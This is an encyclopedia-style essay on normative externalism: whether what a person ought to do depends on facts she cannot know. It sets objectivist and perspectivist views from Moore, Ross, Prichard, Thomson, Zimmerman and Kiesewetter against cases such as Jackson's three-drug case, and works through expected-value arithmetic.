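# Normative externalism: does what you ought to do depend on facts you cannot know?

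## The question, and two kinds of fact an agent may not know

Normative externalism, in the broad sense, is the view in moral philosophy that what a person ought to do can depend on facts that the person cannot know. It is usually introduced with an example about a doctor whose patient will die unless she treats him soon. She has two pills, and after carefully reviewing the evidence she concludes that pill A will cure him and pill B will kill him. The evidence is misleading. Pill A will kill him and pill B will cure him, but she cannot find this out before she must act. Which pill ought she to give?

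*"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) opens with a version of this case and sorts the answers. Objectivists think that what one ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not, so they answer that she ought to give B. Perspectivists think it depends on one's epistemic position, meaning what one believes, knows or has evidence for, so they answer that she ought to give A. Objectivism is one form of normative externalism. Another form concerns moral facts, such as which moral principles are true. Many philosophers accept one form and reject the other.

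Mason (2013) observes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that much of the recent debate centers on a different medical case, which Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. What should she do? Donald Regan had described a choice with the same structure in 1980, and Derek Parfit later set one in a mine. We will call any such choice a three-option case.

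Unlike the doctor with two pills, whose difficulty would disappear if somebody corrected her false belief, Jill has no false belief. She knows that A is not the best treatment and that either B or C is. Most people who hear the case still think that she should give A, so many philosophers regard the case as the main argument against objectivism.

### What the question asks

Objectivists who say that the first doctor ought to give B need not think ill of her for giving A, because they distinguish doing wrong from deserving blame. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham gives an example of what philosophers call blameless wrongdoing. A guest leaves a cloakroom with someone else's jacket, which looks exactly like the guest's own, and has no way of knowing about the mistake. According to the objectivist, the guest has violated the owner's right, but indignation would be out of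 place.

An agent can also be blameworthy without acting wrongly. If the doctor hated her patient and gave him B in order to kill him, she would cure him. An objectivist would have to grant that she gave the pill she ought to have given, but could still condemn her for giving it. Perspectivists can also distinguish wrongness from blame. Kiesewetter notes that T. M. Scanlon does so while holding that what one ought to do depends on one's perspective.

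The dispute is about "ought", a word English speakers use loosely. Some philosophers say only that the doctor ought to give A relative to her evidence and B relative to the facts. Kiesewetter objects that the doctor has to make a decision. She can consistently believe both statements, but she cannot rationally intend both to give A and not to give it, so she needs a single "ought" that settles what to do. This is the deliberative ought, the one in the question "What ought I to do?" It is connected with action by a requirement of rationality that John Broome calls enkrasia, which is that a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. Graham, who writes about moral wrongness in particular, similarly identifies the disputed notion as the one a morally conscientious person has in mind when she asks herself what it would be wrong to do.

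Perspectivists disagree about whether what the doctor ought to do depends on her beliefs or her evidence. Suppose she had read a report showing beyond reasonable doubt that B was the cure, but had refused to believe it because she was fond of A. On a belief-relative view she still ought to give A, since she thinks it will work, whereas on an evidence-relative view she ought to give B. Evidence in this debate means whatever justifies a belief, whether or not the person forms it. Kiesewetter thinks of it as the facts a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly.

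The phrase "cannot access" covers several degrees of ignorance. The stubborn doctor does not know which pill cures, although she has the evidence. The original doctor's evidence does not support the truth, though a colleague down the corridor might know it. There are also facts that nobody could know in time. In *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross (1939) imagines a man who has promised to return a book and posts it carelessly. It still arrives, because of vigilance at the Post Office that nobody could have foreseen.

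Thoroughgoing objectivists think that what you ought to do can depend even on facts no human being could know. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an objectivist for decades, later excluded such facts. As Kiesewetter roughly states her later view, "ought" depends only on facts that are or could be available to some human being. The verdict about the doctor with two pills stays the same on this view, provided that somebody could find out what the pills do.

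### Moore, Prichard and Ross

G. E. Moore gave objectivism its classic statement in *Ethics* (1912). Moore held that the rightness of an action depends on its actual consequences, and recognised that bad luck poses a problem for this view. A man may carefully choose the course that all the evidence favours, only for an accident to make it turn out worse than the alternative. Moore answered that the man acted wrongly but is not to blame. Others would have been justified beforehand in telling him that he ought to take that course, but what they told him would have been false. Moore also accepted that a person can deserve severe condemnation for an act that was in fact right. Graham credits Moore with the most famous use of the distinction between wrongdoing and blame.

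W. D. Ross took the objectivist side in *The Right and the Good* (1930), though he did not share Moore's view that only consequences count. The example of the posted book comes from this earlier work, and Zimmerman (2007) uses it in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* to reconstruct Ross's position. If I have promised to return your book by Friday, I do my duty if and only if you have it by Friday, however well or badly I pack it. "Success and failure are the only test, and a sufficient test," Ross wrote. He admitted that this result was curious, but explained it away by saying that the careless sender behaves badly even while doing his duty. Zimmerman complains that Ross asserted this account of duty more than he argued for it. That seems fair, because one of Ross's objections to the rival accounts simply assumed that doing one's duty meant doing the thing promised.

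Two years later H. A. Prichard gave a lecture called "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", which appears in the collection *Moral Writings* (2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he led the group of Oxford moral philosophers to which Ross belonged. In the lecture he asked whether a person's obligation depends on features of the situation or on features of the person's thoughts about it.

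Ross's later summary of the lecture preserves its best example, in which a driver is about to come out of a side road onto a main road. If her duty depends on the facts, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. If she slows down and finds the road empty, she ought to conclude that she was mistaken in thinking she had to, but hardly anyone would conclude that. Prichard also objected more generally that nobody ever knows for certain that an act will have the effect that would make it a duty, so on the objective view nobody ever knows that she has any particular duty.

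Prichard saw that the subjective view had its own difficulty, since it is hard to see how an act could become a duty because somebody thinks it likely to help. He answered by considering what we can be obliged to do. A man who tries to move his hand may have become paralysed since he last tried, and his effort is the same whether or not the hand moves. Prichard concluded that we can only have an obligation to set ourselves to bring something about. He also argued that when we say a man ought to do something, we are describing the man and not the act, and there is nothing strange in a fact about a man depending on what he thinks.

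In *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross wrote, "I owe my conversion to Professor Prichard's Lecture," and called its reasoning conclusive. The reasoning is not quite conclusive, because an objectivist can still give Moore's reply that a driver who races out on to an empty main road does nothing wrong but deserves blame for the risk. The complaint about knowledge also applies to the subjective view, though less severely. Prichard conceded that a person may be unable to tell whether she thinks an effect likely enough to create a duty, and she may then have a duty that she cannot discover.

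### When the agent is also wrong about morality

Prichard's title mentions only ignorance of fact, but a person can also be ignorant of moral principles. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, illustrates the difference by comparing a driver who habitually runs red lights with a hesitant meat-eater. The driver does not know whether she will kill anyone, though she knows that anyone she might kill matters morally. The meat-eater knows that a steak dinner requires killing a cow but does not know how much a cow matters.

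A doctor can be ignorant of both kinds of fact at once. Suppose the doctor with the two pills knows that her patient cannot pay, and falsely believes that she owes nothing to such patients. Giving him B best suits the actual facts and the true principles. Giving him A best suits the facts as she takes them to be and the true principles. Sending him away best suits the facts as she takes them to be and her own principles.

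Ross distinguished acts along these lines in 1939, and his answer implies that the doctor should send the patient away. He argued that we ought to do only what we can do while knowing, or at least believing, that it is our duty, and this doctor cannot treat the patient while believing that. Ross acknowledged a "double dose of subjectivity" in this account and tried to qualify it. He held that the doctor does her duty in one sense, but that her conscience is mistaken and she should be rather ashamed of an act that is right because of her moral error.

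A philosopher can thus hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's own beliefs or evidence about ordinary facts, about moral principles, about both or about neither. Three of these four positions have well-known defenders.

| | The true moral principles are the standard | The agent's beliefs or evidence about moral principles help to set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **All the ordinary facts count** | Moore in 1912 | Empty |
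| **The agent's beliefs or evidence about ordinary facts count** | Weatherson | Ross in 1939 |

Weatherson's combination is the least obvious of the three. He thinks that what an agent ought to do depends on her uncertainty about ordinary facts, but not on her uncertainty about moral principles. On his view, a driver who runs red lights acts immorally even if she never hits anyone, because she endangers people. If eating meat is wrong, the meat-eater ought to stop, but the mere probability that it is wrong should not change what she does. Weatherson admits that this last claim is not intuitive, and he defends it chiefly by attacking the analogy between moral and physical risk.

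Several others belong in the same cell. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, allows that "should" has an objective and a subjective sense, but argues that even in the subjective sense, what a person should do usually depends on her non-moral beliefs alone. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, holds that moral facts affect what we ought to do no matter what, while ordinary facts do so only insofar as we are aware of them. Jackson, who gave the best-known case against objectivism, seems to belong here as well. On Mason's reading, he judges an act by the beliefs the agent actually has and the values that are actually correct, which makes him an externalist about values.

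The more recent writers Sepielli and Field also belong in the bottom right-hand cell, though their approaches differ from Ross's. Ross asked only what the agent thinks her duty is, whereas Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers whether we can treat uncertainty about fundamental morality more or less as we treat uncertainty about ordinary facts, which involves giving moral claims intermediate probabilities. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, also resists the division that Weatherson and Harman make, and argues that the apparent differences between the two kinds of uncertainty come from particular features of the examples.

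No prominent philosopher holds the remaining view, on which what the doctor ought to do depends on hidden facts about the pills but not on hidden facts about morality. Zimmerman mentions in a footnote that one could define a kind of rightness by the agent's moral opinions alone, and that Ross never discussed it. Hedden's reasoning suggests why few people accept the idea. A person can in principle work out the moral facts, but ordinary facts may be out of reach even in principle. If only one kind of ignorance changes what a person ought to do, ignorance of ordinary facts therefore seems the better candidate.

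The table groups together some positions that differ. Mason separates the agent's beliefs about her situation, the probabilities she assigns and the values she relies on, and points out that a theory can use either the ones she actually has or the ones it would be reasonable for her to have. For values, it can also use the correct ones. Mason uses the beliefs, probabilities and understanding of value that a reasonable agent would have. This puts Mason in the same cell as Ross, but on Mason's view a doctor's eccentric convictions about payment would not determine what she ought to do.

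"Normative externalism" usually has a narrower meaning than the one used so far. In the 2014 paper and in Weatherson's book *Normative Externalism* (2019), it means only the view in the left-hand column, that the true principles are the standard whatever the agent believes or has reason to believe about them. "Internalism" and "externalism" are also used in separate disputes about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate, whether a person's reasons must connect with what she already wants, and whether only what lies within a believer's mind can justify a belief. For example, Russell (2020) points out in a review of the book that Weatherson's view is compatible with the internalist idea that a person's evidence consists entirely of her own mental states.

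## The view that all the facts settle what you ought to do

Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen could help by turning on the light. Chen believes that flipping the switch will only turn on the light, and all her evidence supports this belief. But somebody has connected the switch to a bomb, and if she flips it the explosion will kill twenty innocent people. Graham calls this case Switch and uses it to introduce a defence of objectivism. Objectivists generally hold that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch because she would kill twenty people whom she could have avoided killing.

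Graham states the view in terms of grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of others. An agent's subjective circumstances are the facts about how the world seems from her perspective, whether that means what she believes or what her evidence indicates. Her objective circumstances are all the remaining facts. Objectivism is the view that the moral status of an act (whether it is wrong or not) is grounded wholly in the agent's objective circumstances. Subjectivism is the view that it is grounded wholly in her subjective circumstances, and what Graham calls ecumenism is the view that it is grounded partly in each. These views cover every possibility and exclude one another, so anyone who thinks that acts have a moral status must accept exactly one of them.

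Subjectivism in this sense is stricter than perspectivism, and several well-known perspectivists do not hold it. Zimmerman and Kiesewetter think that what an agent ought to do depends mainly on her evidence, but also on what she is able to do, and her evidence can mislead her about that. If a thief has emptied the medicine cabinet, a doctor cannot be obliged to give the pill she reasonably believes is inside. Graham therefore counts both as ecumenists. Jackson is an ecumenist for a different reason, which is that he thinks what an agent ought to do depends on both her beliefs and the correct values.

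This explains why Graham offers only a "qualified" defence of objectivism. He thinks that some arguments refute subjectivism and that none conclusively refutes objectivism. But he allows that one of the arguments against objectivism may work, in which case some form of ecumenism would be true. This is a large concession, because objectivism's most active opponents today are mostly ecumenists, not subjectivists like the three he lists (Prichard, the later Ross and Frances Howard-Snyder). Even if the arguments against subjectivism succeed, wrongness could still depend partly on an agent's perspective.

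Another problem for strict objectivism is that, despite its usual slogan, it does not count all the facts. It excludes facts about what Chen believes. Kiesewetter points out that if a person's ignorance could never help determine what she ought to do, it would seem that nobody ever ought to learn anything. An objectivist can perhaps reply that a doctor ought to read her patient's chart because reading it will lead to a cure, which is a fact about the world even if it is true only because she has not already read the chart. Lying is harder to explain, because to lie is to say what one believes to be false. A strict objectivist cannot appeal to that belief to explain why the lie is wrong, and has to appeal to something else, such as the harm done.

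### Moore's version and Thomson's

Objectivists disagree about which facts matter. For Moore, only an action's total consequences do. Broad (1914) found Moore's theory simpler than Bertrand Russell's, which brought in the probable consequences of actions, but "at first sight, much more paradoxical". Other moral theories can also take an objectivist form. Spelman observes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017) that the classic statements of consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics all require agents to do what actually maximises value, accords with the categorical imperative or is virtuous, rather than what they believe, or have evidence, meets these standards.

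In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) defends an objectivism built around rights, and disagrees with Moore about probability. Suppose that kicking A will very probably save B's life. I kick A, but B dies anyway. On Moore's view the kick was wrong, since it hurt A and helped nobody. Thomson thinks it more natural to say that the kick was permissible, because it gave B what she calls an advantage. She measures an advantage by multiplying the increase in B's chance of getting something by how good it would be for B to get it. She admits that she knows of no good argument for either verdict, but thinks that hers will help to solve another problem in the theory of rights.

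Thomson means the actual probability, which an agent can misjudge, as when someone thinks a six is due on the next throw of a die because none has come up lately. She complains that Moore dismissed probabilities only because he had confused them with people's estimates. But it is hard to say what a probability is, apart from anyone's estimate, in a case like this one. If B's injuries were already untreatable, someone who knew all the facts would have given him no chance, and Thomson's verdict would be the same as Moore's.

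### Blameless wrongdoing

Most people who hear about Switch feel that Chen does nothing wrong. Graham thinks this intuition carries little weight against objectivists, who can say that people are noticing Chen's innocence. On this view, she acts wrongly but blamelessly, like the guest who takes the wrong jacket from the cloakroom, though with far worse results. Graham follows P. F. Strawson in connecting blame with emotions. A person is blameworthy for an act if and only if it would be appropriate for her to feel guilty about it, or for others to feel resentment or indignation towards her.

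The same account has the stranger implication that a person can deserve blame for failing to do something wrong. Suppose Chen is too lazy to flip the switch and leaves Gomez groping about. She believes she could help him without harming or inconveniencing anyone, and people generally ought to give such help, so she deserves blame for refusing. But twenty people are alive because she left the switch alone, and according to the objectivist, flipping it would have been wrong.

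Moore also accepted this kind of result, but he understood blame differently. He thought that to say someone deserves blame is to say that it would be right to blame him, and he judged whether it would be right by what good the blame would do. Blaming a careful man for an accident would serve no purpose. This is a problem for Moore because blaming someone is an act, and on his theory its rightness depends on its actual consequences. If blaming Chen happened by fluke to do a great deal of good, she would deserve it. Graham's account avoids the problem, since whether resentment is appropriate does not depend on whether it is useful.

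If blame is understood in Graham's way, the objectivist can describe Switch consistently. So can the perspectivist, who says that Chen is blameless because she did nothing wrong. The distinction therefore protects objectivism from the example but gives no reason to accept objectivism.

### Reasons for accepting it

One reason for this view comes from how we deliberate. Kiesewetter notes that when we make up our minds about something, we normally suppose that what we are thinking about does not depend on our perspective on it. Objectivists hold that thinking about what to do is no exception, so a person can be fully justified in believing that she ought to do something and still be mistaken.

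Thomson's example is a father called Bloggs, whose baby has a fever. After careful thought he concludes that it is best to starve a fever, so he does not feed the baby, and it dies. If he did his best to find out what to do, we will not blame him. Thomson imagines a doctor telling Bloggs that she quite understands and that it was not his fault, but that he ought to have given the baby aspirin in apple juice. Thomson can find no sense of "ought" in which Bloggs was correct that he ought to starve the baby.

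This is persuasive, but perspectivists can accept part of it. Someone who thinks that what we ought to do depends on our evidence can also say that Bloggs was wrong, if his evidence did not support the old saying. The argument supports objectivism over perspectivism only if he would still have been wrong had every book and neighbour available to him recommended starvation. Thomson's doctor would probably say that he would have been, but she is speaking afterwards and knows more than Bloggs did, and perspectivists have their own account of what better-informed people mean when they give advice.

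Thomson argues for this view by appealing to rights. In a case she calls Day's End, B comes home at nine o'clock, as he always does, and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a small flash of lightning in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour, A. Thomson holds that B infringed a right of A's, because people have a right that others not cause them harm, and B caused A harm.

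Thomson denies that A has a right only against harm that is somebody's fault. If B had known what would happen and flipped the switch anyway, he would plainly have infringed A's right, and she cannot see how A could have a right that B not burn him culpably without having a right that B not burn him. She also describes a manufacturer who has contracted to supply a hundred widgets to each of two companies and then finds, through no fault of his own, that he can make only a hundred in time. Whatever he does, he will infringe at least one company's right to a delivery.

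The manufacturer case is the more convincing of the two, because he made a promise with no condition about fault. Thomson's argument about Day's End relies partly on her decision to use "ought" objectively throughout the book. She invites readers who think the word has two senses to write "objective" in front of it wherever it occurs. Since she also explains rights in terms of what others ought to do, a reader who rejects her use of "ought" can reject her conclusion about A's rights. Her verdict is also odd, because a probable benefit is enough to justify my kicking A to save B even if the benefit never arrives, while in Day's End a wildly improbable harm counts fully against B.

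A perspectivist has to say something about rights in reply. According to Zimmerman, if I promise to return your book by Friday, my obligation is to do whatever is most likely to get it to you by then. He recognises that this raises the question of what you have a right to. If you have a right to the book itself, I can fulfil my obligation to you without satisfying your right, which is awkward.

One might also argue for objectivism from the duty to compensate people for accidents. Someone who breaks your nose ought normally to pay for the treatment, and it is natural to think that people owe repair even for harm they could not have foreseen. If B owes A something, perhaps that is because he did what he ought not to have done. Thomson does not argue this way. She says that B need not compensate A, because whether a person owes compensation depends partly on whether he was at fault. And even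 if B did owe A something, that would not prove that he acted wrongly. If I kick A to save B, I may well owe A something for the bruise even though I was right to kick him.

Regret looks more promising. Bernard Williams used the term "agent regret" for what people feel about bad outcomes they caused, even blamelessly. A stranger who reads about A's burns in the newspaper will think it sad and move on, but B will still shudder at the memory years later. We would think less of B if he reacted as the stranger did, and the best explanation might be that he infringed A's right.

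Thomson finds the idea very attractive but rejects it because of another example. Suppose a woman leaves her baby on my doorstep on a cold night, hoping I will find it. I have gone to bed early and don't know the baby is there, and by morning it is dead. I will feel terrible for years, and it is fitting that I should. But in Thomson's view I infringed no right of the baby's, because nobody has a right to be saved. So this kind of regret does not show that the person who feels it has infringed a right.

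An objectivist who cares less about rights could answer that I ought to have opened the door, just as B ought to have left the light off, and that regret is a response to both failures. That is possible, but we can explain the regret more simply by how close each of us came to preventing a disaster, and a perspectivist can accept that explanation.

### Consequences that nobody can know

If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, it depends on events long after the agent's death. A delay of a few seconds changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Moore's theory gives no firm verdict even on Switch. Flipping the switch will kill twenty people, but for all anyone knows the explosion will also prevent a war two centuries from now.

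Thomson's theory faces a version of the same problem, because she thinks causation can pass through coincidences and other people's choices. She imagines that on a very hot day a neighbour asks her, "Hot enough for you?" The remark sends her into a rage and she shoots the mailman in the foot. She concludes that the neighbour caused the mailman's injury, that other things being equal he ought not to have made the remark, and that he infringed the mailman's right by making it. It follows that when we greet someone, none of us can be sure that we are not violating a third person's rights.

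Objectivists can reply that a truth may exist even if nobody can discover it. A student choosing between two careers cannot know which will make her happier over her whole life, but she does not conclude that there is no answer. Objectivists can also repeat Moore's point that probabilities can justify us in believing that an act is right.

Moore's point is less secure than it looks. Suppose Chen finds out about the bomb. Leaving the switch alone will save twenty lives now. Suppose also that the remote effects of leaving it alone will be either a thousand lives better or a thousand lives worse than those of flipping it, and that she has no reason to think one more likely than the other. Leaving it alone will then turn out either 1,020 lives better or 980 lives worse. The chance that it is the better act overall is exactly one half, so she has no justification for believing that it is what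 she objectively ought to do. Its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, is still higher by twenty lives:

½ × 1,020 − ½ × 980 = 20.

Obviously she should leave the switch alone. A perspectivist who goes by expected value can say so directly, because the remote effects cancel out in expectation. Moore can agree that leaving it alone is sensible, but he can't justify this by saying that it is probably right. Cases with three options raise the same difficulty without depending on effects in the distant future.

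An objectivist who is not a consequentialist has a better answer. Suppose I promised to return your book by Friday. If, as the early Ross thought, I do my duty by getting it to you on time, we can both find out by Friday whether I have done it. The book's effects on readers in two hundred years don't change whether I kept my promise. The objection is therefore strongest against Moore. It also counts against Thomson to the extent that she gives people rights against harms caused through any chain of events. She could avoid much of the objection by limiting these rights to harms that come about in more ordinary ways, but then she would have to give up her verdict on Day's End.

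### Whether this "ought" has any work to do

Spelman objects that objectivists have separated obligation from the things that make it matter. In his example, Amanda sees smoke coming from a hotel room, cannot open the door, and pulls the fire alarm on her way out. A criminal has rigged the alarm to set off a bomb, which kills several people. The fire alone would have killed nobody. Amanda might well say later that she should not have pulled the alarm, but Spelman thinks she would never say she had violated a moral obligation. He infers that she had not.

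He supports this with an argument about punishment. Someone who violates a legal obligation is subject to legal punishment. He argues that moral obligations work the same way, except that they are always just, so a person who violates one deserves punishment. If objectivism were true, a doctor whose well-chosen drug unexpectedly killed her patient would deserve punishment, which is absurd.

Thomson's manufacturer is a counterexample, or close to one. He had an obligation to each company and could not fulfil both, yet nobody thinks he deserves to be punished. Spelman could say that the manufacturer's obligation lapsed when it became impossible to meet, but the company that doesn't get its widgets will disagree. The remark about Amanda is harder to dismiss, because "You violated a moral obligation" sounds much more like an accusation than "you ought not to have done that". Objectivists have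 to say that it sounds like one only because people who violate obligations are so often to blame.

Spelman grants that what actually happens matters. He proposes calling the act that is in fact best "morally best" and reserving "obligatory" for what the agent believes is best. We could then say everything objectivists want to say about Chen, namely that it would have been better if she had left the switch alone, without accusing her of wrongdoing.

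*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post replying to Graham, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Graham holds that objective wrongness matters even when nobody is to blame, because it is what a conscientious person ultimately wants to avoid. The post agrees that her ultimate concern is with something objective but denies that it is wrongness. Suppose that tomorrow you will be able to help someone a lot, a little or not at all, and you expect to wrongly choose to help a little. You then learn that, through no fault of your own, you may become unable to help at all. If your ultimate aim were to avoid acting wrongly, this would be welcome news, because you cannot be required to do what you are unable to do. But a good person would be sorry to hear it. According to the post, she cares about how much better some acts are than others.

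Graham has a partial defence, since he distinguishes a conscientious person from a virtuous one. His conscientious person takes great care to avoid wrongdoing but need not care about doing more good than duty requires. Such a person might be relieved to lose the power to help. But the more she differs from a good person, the less obvious it is that we should use her concerns to work out what "ought" means.

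Replacing "wrong" with "not best" would still not be enough, because a ranking of acts from best to worst does not show which are permissible and which are wrong. Spelman himself points out that giving more to charity may be better than what one is obliged to do, so an act can fall short of the best without being wrong. Calling the guest's act "not best" also understates the complaint the jacket's owner can make, since the jacket was hers and the guest had no right to it.

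## The view that your evidence or your beliefs settle it

Perspectivists think Chen may flip the switch, whether they go by her beliefs or her evidence. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a case in which beliefs and evidence give different answers. One drug would in fact be best for Jill's patient John. Jill believes a second drug would be best, but the evidence available to her, which she has not used properly, points to a third. Objectivists say she ought to give him the first drug. On a belief-relative view she ought to give him the second, and on an evidence-relative view the third.

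### What the agent believes

Prichard and the later Ross held belief-relative views. Suppose that a man near me seems to have fainted. For Prichard, whether I ought to shout depends on how likely I think it is that he has fainted and that shouting would revive him. It can't depend on how likely these things really are, because Prichard denied that there are any probabilities in nature, as Ross reports in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, the chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* that describes his own conversion. On this view, when I say that the man has probably fainted, I can only be expressing a fact about my own state of mind.

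This argument leaves out the possibility that a probability is the degree of confidence a person's evidence warrants, which is neither a feature of the man on the ground nor a report of how confident anybody is. Ross's own argument has a similar gap. He asked what it would be reasonable for a man to do if he wanted to do his duty. He ruled out acts that would succeed only through an unforeseeable accident and acts that only a wiser or better-informed person would expect to succeed, and concluded that the reasonable act is the one the man himself thinks likely to succeed. But a man can have all the information he needs and misread it, and then it is not obvious that following his own opinion is reasonable. Zimmerman remarks that Ross seems to have thought that the evidence-relative view reduced to the belief-relative one.

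Jackson's position is harder to classify. Mason reads him as combining the agent's actual beliefs with probability estimates that are apparently meant to be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he rejected objectivism without committing himself to either form of perspectivism. His three-drug case is compatible with both forms, since Jill has studied the literature carefully and her opinions agree with her evidence.

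Most perspectivists now reject the belief-relative view because it lets people escape a duty by ignoring overwhelming evidence. If beliefs settle the matter, the stubborn doctor who was fond of pill A would have had a different duty if she had believed the report she read. A defender could say that she did wrong earlier, when she failed to weigh the report properly. But surely we also object to her giving the pill. And if it never occurred to her that she should weigh the report properly, it is hard to see how even that earlier failure was wrong on a belief-relative view.

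Mason lists Zimmerman's other objections to the view that we ought to do whatever we believe is best. The view implies that we can always discover our duties by introspection, that a person with no opinion about what is best has no duties, and that Hitler acted rightly if he thought he did. The last objection applies to Ross, who counted the agent's moral beliefs as well as factual ones. It does not apply in the same way to someone who combines the agent's factual beliefs with the correct values, although a fanatic's factual beliefs may also be monstrous.

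In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) mentions a subtler version, on which our obligations depend on the reasons we would have if our relevant beliefs were true. He does not accept it, but he thinks it is harder to rule out than the view that we ought to do whatever we believe is best. The stubborn doctor is still a problem for this version, because if her belief that A would cure her patient were true, she would have an excellent reason to give him A.

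### Working out the best bet

Zimmerman calls his position the Prospective View, and philosophers often call it prospectivism. He first states it, in what he admits is a rough form, as the view that an agent ought to do what is probably best, given the evidence. This version is inadequate because the option most likely to be best may also risk a terrible outcome.

We can see this by putting numbers into Jackson's case. Let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1000, and suppose for simplicity that drug A is certain to bring partial relief. Written as a formula, the expected value of an act *a* is

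EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does *a*, and V(*o*) is the value of that outcome.

| Drug | Expected value | Probability that it is the best drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 8 = 8 | 0 |
| B | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1000) = −495 | ½ |
| C | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1000) = −495 | ½ |

A has by far the highest expected value, but it is the only drug that Jill knows is not the best. A rule of doing what is most likely to be best would therefore have her toss a coin between B and C. If a faint clue raised the probability that B is the cure to 51 per cent, B would "probably" be the best option, and Zimmerman's first formulation would require her to give it, even though its expected value would still be −484.9. Jill should prefer B to A only if 10*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) is greater than 8, where *p* is the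 probability that B is the cure, which means she would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure.

The result does not depend much on the numbers. At even odds, A has the highest expected value as long as death is worth less than 6 on this scale, and everyone would rank death far below a milder skin complaint. Smith (2011) reports in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* that Zimmerman uses 40 for partial relief, 50 for a cure and −100 for death. The safe drug then scores 40 and the other two score −25 each.

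The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes expected utility theory, which ranks options in this way, as the orthodox account of decisions under uncertainty outside ethics. Prospectivists need not think it is always the right account within ethics. Mason suggests that when the risks fall mainly on one person or group, it may be more appropriate to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Zimmerman's considered position is that we ought to choose our "best bet", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. The best bet will often be the act with the highest expected value, but he leaves room for a more complicated rule.

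He also extends the calculation to uncertainty about values. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece illustrates why with another choice for Jill. A safe drug will relieve her patient's condition. Two others will cure it completely, but preparing one requires killing a dog, and preparing the other requires wiping out an unremarkable species of lichen. Her guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance but won't say which. Jill knows all the relevant ordinary facts, yet it seems sensible for her to choose the safe drug.

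Zimmerman therefore replaces the true value of each outcome with an average of the values it might have, weighted by how probable each is given the agent's evidence. He calls the result "expectable" value. Weatherson would object to this step.

### Values or reasons

Zimmerman means prospectivism to be compatible with any moral theory. A utilitarian ranks acts by how much happiness they produce. A Kantian may rank them by whether one could will that everybody act on the same maxim, the principle behind the act. Either can then say that we ought to do the act that actually ranks first, or the act that ranks first in prospect.

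Kiesewetter argues that this framework is less neutral than it looks. A traditional Kantian thinks that an act is obligatory if and only if it is the only one with a universalizable maxim, while a probabilistic Kantian thinks that it is obligatory if and only if it is *probably* the only one. Zimmerman would say that they agree about what matters morally and disagree about whether ignorance affects our duties. But it is unclear what "what matters morally" means. If it means something valuable independently of what is right, many Kantians do not believe in any such thing. If it means whatever makes acts obligatory, the probability itself is what matters to the probabilistic Kantian, and she thinks that we ought to do the act that is actually best by that standard. Zimmerman's definitions would then make her an objectivist, even though she thinks that our duties depend on our evidence.

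Kiesewetter prefers to state perspectivism in terms of reasons, meaning facts that count for or against an act. On this view, a fact is a reason for a person only if it is part of her evidence, a condition Jonathan Dancy called an "epistemic filter". Suppose that drug B is in fact the cure. Jill's evidence does not include this fact, so it is not a reason for her to give B. Her evidence does include the facts that A will help John and that B has an even chance of killing him, so she has most reason to give A.

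Errol Lord reaches the same verdict slightly differently, as Schneider (2026) points out in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*. Lord allows that there are reasons a person cannot access but holds that they don't affect what she ought to do.

Another advantage of talking about reasons is that it covers beliefs as well as acts. We can ask what Jill ought to believe about the drugs, and the answer seems to depend on her evidence, not on how valuable a true belief about them would be to her.

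This is a good criticism of how Zimmerman defines the dispute, but a weaker objection to his account of how to choose. Calling the risk of death a strong reason against giving B doesn't specify how strong it is. If the risk fell from one half to one in a thousand, the expected value of B would be 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99, slightly higher than A's. Some such trade-off must be right for small enough risks, and a theory of reasons has to get it from some other source.

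### Evidence now and evidence later

Kiesewetter's other criticism is that Zimmerman uses the wrong evidence when an act lies in the future. Suppose it is three o'clock, Jill has to treat John at five, and an unopened letter from a laboratory says that B is the cure. If the evidence she has at three settles what she ought to do at five, she ought to give A, and her duty will change when she opens the letter. Kiesewetter holds that she already ought to give B at five, because her duty depends on the evidence she would have by then if she did everything she had decisive reason to do in the meantime, including opening the letter. He calls such a course of action normatively optimal.

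When she has to act at once, only her present evidence counts. If five o'clock comes and she has left the letter unopened, she ought to give A. She had a duty at three that she no longer has at five, and promises work in the same way. Suppose that on Monday I promise to help you on Friday, and on Tuesday I am tempted to leave on a trip that would make this impossible. I ought to stay, because I ought to help you on Friday. This is true even if I know that I am weak and will leave, and that by Friday I will have no obligation to help because I will no longer be able to.

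Kiesewetter's account helps perspectivists explain how a better-informed colleague can give Jill true advice. He also supports it by arguing that a person must be able to do what she now has decisive reason to do without making it inevitable that she will go against some other decisive reason. He says he knows of no argument for tying our future duties to our present evidence, and suspects that people generalize from cases where we must act immediately.

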